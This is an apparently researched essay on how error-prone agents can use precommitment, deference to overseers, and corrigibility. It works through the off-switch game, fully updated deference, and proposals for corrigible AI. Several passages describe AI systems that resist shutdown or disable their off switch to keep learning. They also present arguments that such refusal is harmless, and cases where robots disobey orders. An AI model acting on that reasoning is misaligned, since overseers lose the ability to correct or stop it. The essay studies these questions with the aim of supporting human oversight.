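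The model assumes that the later self errs in one known direction. An agent that slips in both directions would also need an upper limit on saving. But the argument for forbidding choices that no new information could justify applies to slips too, and is simpler there, because the agent loses nothing by removing an option it would never want.

### A rule from the same fallible agent

The main objection to committing in advance is that an agent that expects to make mistakes may also make one when it chooses the rule. If the agent is partly naive, meaning that it underestimates its bias, it may choose a rule that is too weak.

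An agent can benefit from binding itself to a policy if it then has to be right only once. Suppose it faces 100 choices, each with an independent 1% chance of a fatal error. It survives them all with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it instead adopts one rule that settles all 100 choices and has a 1% chance of being fatally wrong, it survives with probability 99%.

A rule that covers 100 situations in advance is probably harder to get right than any single choice. But with these numbers, the agent should still prefer the rule if the rule's chance of being fatally wrong is below about 63%.

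The advantage shrinks if the errors share a cause. Suppose that only some agents have a fault that produces fatal errors, but that the average error rate is still 1% per choice. An agent that doesn't know whether it has the fault faces these odds:

| Share of agents with the fault | Error rate per choice for those agents | Chance of surviving 100 separate choices |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 37% |
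| 50% | 2% | 57% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% |
| 5% | 20% | 95% |
| 1% | 100% | 99% |

In the last row, an agent either gets everything right or fails at the first choice, so the rule has no advantage at all.

The agent also has to follow the rule correctly. If it has a 0.1% chance of a fatal slip each of the 100 times it applies the rule, its chance of survival falls from 99% to about 90%. If it slips 1% of the time, the rule doesn't help, because the agent again faces 100 separate risks, plus the risk of a bad rule.

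When mistakes aren't fatal, the rule's advantage may disappear or reverse. Suppose each mistake loses 1 and the agent can't repair it. If the agent makes 100 separate choices, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, it loses 1 on average. If it adopts the rule, it also loses 1 on average, because there is a 1% chance that the rule is wrong and all 100 choices are mistakes. If the agent can repair nine-tenths of the damage from a single mistake but can't change a bad rule, it loses an average of 0.1 with separate choices and still loses 1 with the rule.

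Even when errors can be fatal, separate choices are safer than the rule if the agent can catch and repair more than about 99% of its mistakes in time. If the rule has a 5% chance of being wrong, the agent needs to catch and repair only about 95%.

An agent could make its rule easier to repeal, but then it could also repeal the rule when tempted. One compromise is to require a delay before the repeal takes effect. Someone who must give a month's notice to withdraw from a savings plan can still get out of a bad plan, but can't withdraw on impulse.

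### Rules against your own clever reasons

Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed rules for people who have grounds to distrust their own reasoning. LessWrong's *ethical injunction* entry describes these as rules against doing something even when you have concluded it is right. For example, you shouldn't rob a bank even if you plan to give the money to a good cause.

Yudkowsky argues in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that people run on "corrupted hardware". Seizing power may seem altruistic to them, but this feeling is poor evidence that seizing power would benefit others. He therefore proposes a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would be a net benefit.

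Heiner's condition shows how this could make sense, paradoxical as it sounds. Suppose seizing power would help on one occasion in a thousand. A person concludes that it would help on 90% of those occasions, but also on 5% of the others. That conclusion is right less than 2% of the time. The ratio r/w is 18, but the condition requires a ratio above 999 if the gains and losses are equal, and a higher one if a wrongful seizure does more harm than a rightful one does good.

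Someone who knew their own error rate could include it in the calculation and would then refuse to seize power, even without a special rule against it. But a real person has to estimate that rate with the same reasoning they distrust. Anyone who has talked themselves into seizing power has probably also talked themselves into believing that their reasoning is unusually reliable.

Exceptions are a harder problem. In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky recounts the sinking of a ferry in Norway during the Second World War, which killed 18 people and effectively ended the German atomic weapons programme. Yudkowsky thinks Germany probably wouldn't have built the bomb anyway, but can't condemn the sinking. The essay objects more firmly to self-deception, arguing that a clever reason for deceiving yourself is more likely to be a mistake. But if only some rules have exceptions, someone has to decide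 which ones, and an agent that decides in the heat of the moment loses most of the protection the rules give.

Such rules also need a safe alternative to the forbidden act. A rule against robbing banks has one, because refusing to rob a bank rarely causes a disaster. If refusing were as dangerous as acting, a flat prohibition would only replace one kind of fatal error with another.

The objection that a fallible agent chose the rule is weaker here, because the agent can adopt a prohibition that many people have arrived at through long experience instead of inventing one. Their errors are less likely to match its own, though a whole society can share a mistake.

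### Do people want deadlines, and do they work?

People do choose to bind themselves. *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) describes an earlier study by Trope and Fishbach in which participants set their own penalties for failing to undergo small, unpleasant medical procedures. They set higher penalties for more unpleasant procedures.

Ariely and Wertenbroch then studied deadlines. In their first experiment, 99 professionals on a course had to write three papers. One class had evenly spaced deadlines, while students in the other chose their own. Each day past a deadline reduced the grade by 1%, so the grading gave students in the second class no reason to set a deadline before the last day. About three-quarters of them did so anyway. But the class that chose its own deadlines had an average grade of about 86, compared with 89 in the class with imposed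 deadlines.

In another experiment, 60 students proofread three texts. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. Students given evenly spaced deadlines did best, those given a single deadline at the end did worst, and those who set their own came in between. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they procrastinate but only partly solve the problem when left to themselves.

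The proofreading result has not held up. Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the experiment in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* and found that different deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance. According to the version published in 2026, their participants were adults at a large public university in the United States. They didn't repeat the first experiment, but it compared two existing classes, which may have differed in other ways. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010) had also found that regular deadlines on a long task neither reduced procrastination nor helped more people finish.

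The evidence that people want deadlines is stronger. *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2019) found a robust demand for self-imposed deadlines among students with tasks to complete. This suggests that many people foresee their own procrastination, but it doesn't show that they choose an effective remedy. A deadline that doesn't change behaviour only adds a penalty. If an agent errs 20% of the time, and a fine of 20 per error doesn't change that rate, the fine lowers the value of continuing from 80 to 76.

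### Commitments that allow for slips

An agent may also commit itself in order to influence someone else. Game theorists call the agent that commits the leader and the one that responds the follower. In *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Extensive-Form Games with Commitment* (2018), Farina, Marchesi and colleagues studied what happens to such commitments when either player might make a mistake.

In one of their games, the leader can end the game with 5 for each player or let the follower move. The follower can then end it with 10 for the leader and 1 for itself, or hand the move back. If it hands the move back, the follower gets 0 and the leader can take either 0 or 1. If the follower never slips, the leader gets 10 whether it has committed to taking 0 or 1. If the follower slips 10% of the time, the leader averages 9.1 by committing to take 1 and 9 by committing to take 0. A good commitment should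 therefore also cover what to do after a mistake.

Another of their games shows how fragile a commitment can be. The follower can end the game with 1 for each player or let the leader choose between two results, the first worth 10 to the leader and 1 to the follower, and the second worth 0 to both. If the leader commits to the first, the follower gets 1 either way. The usual theory assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so it predicts a payoff of 10 for the leader. But if the leader has any chance of choosing the second by mistake, the follower does better by ending the game, and the leader gets only 1.

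The leader could solve this problem by offering the follower a little more. Suppose the leader slips 5% of the time and can transfer 0.1 of its 10 to the follower. The follower would then expect 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 from letting the leader choose, which is more than 1. The leader would expect 9.9 × 0.95, or about 9.4.

Farina and colleagues show that this fragility comes from the assumption about ties. As slips become rarer, the best commitments under that assumption can converge to one that isn't best when there are no slips. This can't happen if any commitment that is best under some way of breaking the follower's ties counts as a solution. Their definitions also cover both a leader that allows for its own later slips, as in Selten's version of the trembling hand, and one that ignores them, as in van Damme's. A leader that does make errors should allow for them and leave the follower enough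 margin to cooperate despite them.

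## When to let an overseer decide

An agent that can't trust itself to act well, or to choose a good rule in advance, may be able to let someone else decide. Philosophers discuss this mainly as a question about authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities have to earn their position by serving the people who follow them.

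The core of this view is the normal justification thesis. As Darwall explains in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), the usual way to justify one person's authority over another is to show that the second person would comply better with reasons they already have by treating the first person's directives as authoritative. For example, a patient already has reasons to take the right dose of a medicine, and should follow a pharmacist's directions if that would get the dose right more often than working it out themselves.

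Raz also gave the example of Ann, who hears about an investment late in the evening after an exhausting day and has to accept it by midnight. She is too tired to trust any conclusion she might reach about the offer, so she refuses it. Her tiredness is not evidence about whether the investment is good. Raz called it an exclusionary reason, which Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, defines as a reason not to act for certain reasons. Moore notes that Raz also used the idea to explain promises, vows, decisions and deference to experts.

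On this view, the agent should replace its own assessment with the overseer's decision instead of weighing the two together. If a tired doctor asks a pharmacist for a dose and then adjusts it towards their own faulty calculation, they reintroduce part of the error.

Stephen Darwall objects that the thesis offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. You might manage your money better by obeying a shrewd neighbour, but this doesn't give the neighbour a right to command you. The objection matters for whether you owe obedience, but an agent that only wants to make fewer mistakes can defer to the neighbour without settling that question. Raz limited the thesis to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for yourself, which may exclude choosing a spouse.

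### Handing over the second choice

In the earlier choice between taking 70 and continuing towards 100 or 0, suppose the agent errs with probability e at the second square and an overseer would err there with probability d. Continuing and then handing over is worth 100(1 − d), which is better than continuing and deciding alone if d is below e, and better than stopping if d is below 0.3. If the agent errs 40% of the time and the overseer 35%, the overseer is the better decider, but the agent should still take the 70 because continuing and handing over is worth only 65.

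If asking an overseer loses c units of value, handing over the decision has to be worth at least c more than the best alternative. For example, if an error loses 100 units, an agent that errs 20% of the time should give up at most 15 units to let an overseer who errs 5% of the time decide instead.

Raz's advice to set your own assessment aside isn't always best. Suppose the agent and the overseer can each work out the second choice while the 70 is still available. The agent continues if they agree and stops if they disagree. The table shows the results for an agent that errs 20% of the time, which makes deciding alone worth 80.

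| Overseer's error rate | Handing over completely | Stopping after a disagreement, if errors are independent | Stopping after a disagreement, if errors overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90.2 | 87 |
| 20% | 80 | 86.4 | 80 |
| 30% | 70 | 82.6 | 77 |
| 40% | 60 | 78.8 | 74 |

An overseer who is worse than the agent can therefore still be useful as a check, as long as the two make different mistakes. But this only works if the agent has something safe to do when they disagree. Without the safe option worth 70, the agent would have to choose between the two answers, and it should choose the one from whoever errs less.

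### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an act and wants what the human wants, but doesn't know how much the act is worth to the human. Call this value U. The robot has three options:

- It can act without giving the human a chance to intervene, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
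- It can propose the act and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an act of value U. Waiting is at least as good as the other options if

E[π(U) × U] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

A perfectly rational human allows the act exactly when U is positive, so the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive. The left side is then the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, so it can't be lower than the right side. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the argument that free information can't hurt an agent that uses it correctly.

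For example, suppose the act is worth +40 with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4. Acting alone is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0, the same as switching off. With a perfect overseer, waiting is worth 24. If the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability d, whatever the act is worth, waiting is worth

0.6 × 40 × (1 − d) − 0.4 × 60 × d = 24(1 − 2d).

The robot should therefore wait for any overseer who does better than a coin toss. This standard is low only because the robot is so unsure of the act's value. The table shows how the standard changes as the robot becomes more confident that the act is worth +40.

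| Probability that the act is good | Value of acting alone | Value of waiting for a perfect overseer | Highest overseer error rate at which waiting is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 24 | 50% |
| 80% | 20 | 32 | 27% |
| 90% | 30 | 36 | 14% |
| 99% | 39 | 39.6 | 1.5% |

A robot that is certain of U should defer only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

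The authors also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, following the same kind of formula as quantal response. With a noise level of 20, this human would wrongly stop the good act 12% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 5% of the time, so waiting would be worth about 20. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

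σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot's best guess),

where π′ is how steeply the human's approval rises with the value of the act. If the human is perfectly rational and μ is 10, waiting gains about 15 when σ is 50 but only 0.8 when σ is 10.

A robot can also be too uncertain. If it doubts its estimates more than it should, it will propose the wrong acts or keep asking about acts it could safely perform. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excessive uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more acts to choose from.

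Their examples use normal distributions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics.

The robot and the human may also know different things. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues showed that private information can lead a robot to resist shutdown even when it shares the human's goals. If the robot has seen evidence the human hasn't, it may correctly expect the human to stop a good action. Garber and colleagues also found that telling the human more can make the robot less willing to wait.

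### Doubting your goals and doubting yourself

The robot in the off-switch game works out the value of every option correctly and defers because the human knows something it doesn't. An agent that expects its own errors may have all the information it needs and still get the answer wrong.

If the error is in its judgement, the agent can still use the same inequality, but it must enter its track record instead of its confidence. Suppose it is 99% sure that the act is good, but has been right only 60% of the time when it felt this sure. If it entered 99%, it would wait only for an overseer who errs no more than 1.5% of the time, but using the correct figure of 60%, it should wait for any overseer who errs less than half the time.

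When an agent might slip while carrying out a plan, an overseer's value depends on whether it checks the plan or the action. Suppose an act is worth 40 if done correctly and −60 if bungled, the agent has a 10% chance of bungling it, and not acting is worth 0. Acting alone has an expected value of 30. An overseer who errs 5% of the time and checks only the plan lowers this to 28.5, because it sometimes rejects a good plan and can't prevent the slip. If the same overseer sees what the agent is about to do and can still stop it, the expected value rises to 33.9.

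An agent whose goals might change can't count on its later self to ask the overseer, so before any change it has to give the overseer the power to intervene.

### When the agent can find out for itself

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source of information, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

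In the worked example, suppose the human errs 10% of the time, so waiting is worth 24 × 0.8 = 19.2. If the robot could study the human's preferences until it misjudged only 1% of acts like this one, acting on its own conclusion would be worth 24 × 0.98, or about 23.5. The robot would then do better to avoid shutdown and study first.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, develops this into a general objection. An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to defer only until it has learned all it can. After that, it behaves like an agent with a fixed goal, and if the goal is wrong, the human can no longer correct it. Even before then, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown if it expects to learn more later.

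Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about its goal because it doesn't know the colour, but it doesn't consider the possibility that humans don't want the paperclips.

Designers can't easily solve this by making the goal impossible for the agent to learn. If human behaviour reveals the goal, the agent can learn it by watching people. If it doesn't, the agent has no reason to think that humans would pursue the goal better than it would.

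Defenders of the approach reply that an agent which gives some weight to the humans' true goal will tend to learn it. If such an agent refuses to shut down because it concludes that shutdown would be bad for the humans, they argue, it is probably right, so the refusal does no harm. They say the problem is an agent whose list of possible goals leaves out the true one. They are right about that, but the risk of building such an agent is one of the main reasons for having an off switch. People who were sure that the agent would learn the right goal would have much less need to switch it off.

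The objection has less force against an agent that defers because it makes mistakes. Learning everything about the human's preferences won't prevent slips and may not fix faulty reasoning. If the agent's fully considered conclusions are still wrong 20% of the time, it has a reason to defer to someone who errs 5% of the time. But the agent must still believe its error record after thinking the matter through. Arbital asks why it would, since an agent normally revises its view to account for past errors and then trusts the revised view.

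Arbital compares the missing attitude to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tells a traveller that Death will find him in whichever city he flees to. An agent would be in a similar position if it learned that all its conclusions about its goal would be wrong, including any it reached after hearing the warning. Unlike the traveller, however, the agent could escape by shutting down.

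### When the agent's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove an AI system's reason to obey. A human gives instructions to a system that can earn 1 point safely or take a gamble. The gamble is equally likely to earn 2 points or lose 50, depending on a fact that only the human knows. In one system in ten, a sign error makes the loss of 50 look like a gain of 54.

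The faulty system always takes the gamble, so the human loses 50 in 5% of all cases. Even if the human earned 2 in every other case, they would lose 0.6 on average. Adding an instruction to shut down doesn't help, because the system is already certain that the gamble is good. Ryan Carey then considers several remedies.

| Arrangement | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|
| The system decides whether to obey a shutdown instruction | Negative |
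| The programmers hard-code obedience, and the system can't avoid the point where the human gives the instruction | 0.9 |
| Obedience is hard-coded, but the system can avoid that point | Negative |
| The system also gets a large reward for shutting down | 0, because working systems shut down too |
| The reward for shutting down matches what the system expects from continuing, and avoiding the instruction loses it a little | Positive |
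| The same, but avoiding the instruction gains it a little | Negative |

The last two rows differ only in a trivial gain or loss, which shows how fragile such a balance is. Carey concludes that an off switch should depend on one small piece of code that people can check, rather than on all of the agent's beliefs about human values being correct.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly warns that an agent with a wrong view of the human's rationality or values can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent such resistance. But this doesn't mean an agent should always obey. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a robot that receives an order at every step and can use these orders to infer what the human wants. They prove that the best possible robot follows every order only if the human always gives the best order. If the human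 sometimes makes mistakes, the robot can do better by working out what the human wants and occasionally disobeying. For example, a car should give up control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not when a child accidentally presses the button for manual driving.

The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot can eventually gain from disobeying, though it also learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

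This result assumes that the robot has the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues simulated robots with a list of features that the human might care about. A robot with irrelevant features on its list obeyed more often than one with the correct list, and still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot whose list left out something important disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

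Obedience is safer when the robot is more likely to err than the human. Suppose the human's orders are wrong 10% of the time. The robot errs 5% of the time if its model is right, but 60% of the time if its model leaves something out. It should then obey whenever the chance that its model leaves something out is above about 9%.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen to obey based on that order alone. With a common method of inference and a complete list of features, it would nearly always have chosen to obey. If it often would have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying. Carey replies that an agent protected against some errors in its model can still resist correction because of others.

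### When the agent has to decide whether to ask

An agent needs good judgement to choose when to ask for help. Raz's theory of authority has a similar difficulty, because it requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, a condition Placani discusses in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Someone whose judgement is poor enough to need an authority may also be bad at recognising a good one.

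Suppose an agent errs on 20% of its choices, and an overseer would err on 5%. The agent asks the overseer whenever it is unsure, including on 10% of the choices it would have got right. The results depend on how many of its errors it suspects.

| Share of its errors that the agent suspects | Share of choices it hands over | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 20.4% |
| 50% | 18% | 10.9% |
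| 90% | 26% | 3.3% |
| The agent always asks | 100% | 5% |

An agent with good self-knowledge does best by asking selectively, because it keeps the choices on which it is more reliable than the overseer. If it suspects none of its own errors, asking makes the results slightly worse. The language models that could barely tell their good software fixes from bad ones would be closer to the top row of this table than to the third. A fixed rule or the overseer should decide when such an agent has to ask. The driver assistant that couldn't store information about its driver might need the same arrangement, because it had no record of its own to consult.

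The AI researcher Alex Turner has proposed that an agent could check its judgement by taking an "outside view" of itself. Suppose a personal assistant is 99% confident that its boss wants it to wipe a computer. Before wiping it, the assistant simulates itself working for many imaginary bosses, whose wishes it has specified. It then counts how often it was right in the cases where it became equally confident. If it was right about only 120 of 200 such bosses, it should lower its confidence from 99% to 60% and ask its real boss.

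This is a promising answer to fully updated deference, since the agent would override people only when it had grounds to think it knew better. Turner presents it as a way of thinking about the problem rather than a finished method, and notes that the agent would have to decide which simulated cases are similar enough to count. The simulation also has to leave out the outside view or limit how many times it repeats, or it would never end. Another weakness is that the agent supplies the simulated bosses. The test could reveal that the agent draws bad inferences from what people do, but it can't reveal that real bosses don't like paperclips if the agent imagines only bosses who do.

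### Asking before an irreversible mistake

An agent can usually learn by trying things and seeing what happens, but it can't find out which acts are fatal this way, because a fatal mistake leaves no chance to learn. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 choices, it can run an average risk of only about 0.001% at each.

Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives the agent an adviser. When the agent can't rule out that an action leads into a trap (a situation it could never recover from), it lets the adviser act and learns from what the adviser does. Kosoy proved that as the agent gives more weight to the distant future, its average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero. The proof assumes that the adviser avoids traps and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. It also assumes that the agent starts with a finite list of possible environments that includes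 the real one.

Benjamin Plaut and colleagues treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the overall chance of survival is the product of the payoffs. They show that in general a learner must either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, their learner asks less and less often over time and its performance approaches the mentor's.

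The learner asks for help when a situation is unlike those it has already had help with, so it doesn't have to sense that it is about to make a mistake. This suits an agent with poor self-knowledge. But the agent still needs a good measure of similarity, because two situations that look alike to it may differ in a way that matters. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a learner that matches it perfectly has the same chance.

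Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, build the same caution into an AI system's goals. They want the system's only goal to be helping a particular person or group to guide and correct it, and they want it to ask for advice before decisions that are ambiguous or hard to reverse. In one of their examples, an agent finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door and tells the person, because the person can easily reopen the door if closing it was a mistake, whereas food may spoil if the agent wrongly leaves it open. This rule can protect an agent that has no idea how often it errs, but only if it can recognise which acts are hard to reverse.

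### Agents built to accept correction

AI researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues proposed that a corrigible agent should shut down when told to, and should neither prevent people from pressing the shutdown button nor try to get it pressed. It should also make sure that any new agents it builds are corrigible, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

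In Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks for more than this behaviour. The agent should see itself as its programmers do, as an unfinished system that may contain mistakes it can't detect. Ordinary uncertainty about its goal isn't enough, because an agent that treats its programmers as a source of evidence might take them apart to learn everything about them, update its beliefs and then ignore them. Yudkowsky wants the agent to allow that its formula for learning from the programmers may itself be wrong.

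Yudkowsky thinks a fairly simple principle might produce all this behaviour, but he would not rely on a principle that an AI had learned in training. Such a principle might work while the AI was less capable than people and fail once the AI became smarter, so he would use it only as a second line of defence behind specific safeguards.

Paul Christiano is more optimistic in *Corrigibility* (2017). He argues that an agent that tries to do what its overseer currently wants will turn off when the overseer presses the off switch, because that is what the overseer wants. It doesn't need to treat the press as evidence or balance incentives. It can also predict, without an accurate picture of human values, that people dislike being deceived or having their off switch disabled.

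Christiano also argues that corrigibility tends to correct itself. As the theorem about self-modification implies, an agent with a fixed but slightly wrong goal will pass the mistake on to its successors. A corrigible agent that slightly misunderstands its overseer still knows that the overseer would prefer to be understood better. Suppose each new version of an agent adds 2 points of distortion to its goals. The total reaches 40 points after 20 versions if none of the inherited distortion is corrected, but never reaches 7 if each version corrects 30% of what it inherits.

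This argument requires the agent to start out corrigible enough for the corrections to begin. It also applies more to gradual drift than to sudden failures. Christiano grants that learned corrigibility alone doesn't protect against a model that behaves unreliably in new situations.

Another approach is to build deference in directly. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five goals in order of priority: wait for the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects, and do its task. The agent gets +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off. The higher goals have enough weight that no gain on the task can outweigh them. In the one-round off-switch game, the agent always waits, however confident it is and however often the human errs.

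Aran Nayebi also proves a guarantee for agents that don't meet this ideal. In one round, the chance that the agent acts without waiting, lies or has an excessive effect is at most C × ε. Here ε is the agent's shortfall in planning plus four times the largest error in its learned goals, and C depends on the weights. For example, if task rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the five weights are 10, 6, 5, 4 and 1, C can equal 1. If the planning shortfall and the largest error are both 0.02, the chance of a violation is then at most 10%. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the agent's errors, so it depends on how well the agent has learned that waiting comes first.

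If an agent always waits for its overseer's decision, its results are only as good as those decisions. In the worked example, waiting for a human who errs 70% of the time is worth −9.6, while switching off is worth 0. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do net harm, and that an agent can do good without being corrigible. The proof that the human benefits on average assumes that the human stops the agent whenever the act looks worse than shutdown.

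*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. Unlike the off-switch game, this method doesn't require an agent that already tries to do what humans want, and building such an agent is an unsolved problem. Both designs would suit an agent too confident to defer on its own. But neither gives the agent a reason to defer that it would recognise as its own, whereas Raz's thesis does.

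### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, traces most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to three causes. A model may have harmful values, whether obvious or subtle; know too little about itself or its situation; or lack the wisdom to act well on good values. Training is imperfect, so a version of Claude could have one of these faults without knowing it. Anthropic therefore wants people to be able to find and correct such faults, and asks Claude not to undermine that ability.

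This argument applies even if Claude thinks its values are probably good. Suppose resisting a correction would gain 1 if Claude's values were good and lose 100 if they were flawed. Claude should then resist only if the chance of a flaw was below about 1%. Claude's estimate of that chance could also be flawed, and its overseers couldn't easily check it. Like the tired doctor, Claude may have reasoned correctly this time and still do better to follow a policy that suits everyone in its position.

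The constitution allows Claude to object strongly through legitimate channels and to refuse to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, but not to resist correction by lying or sabotage. Claude also doesn't have to obey someone just because they control its weights, the numbers that make up the model. In the off-switch game, Claude would be allowed to propose an act or do nothing, but not to bypass the human.

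One objection is that a model trained to refuse some orders may become less willing to accept correction in general. Another is that Claude has to judge whether the person correcting it has the right to, which is again the problem Placani raises for Raz. A model with flawed values might misjudge this. But if the mistake only makes it refuse to help, its overseers can still retrain it or switch it off.
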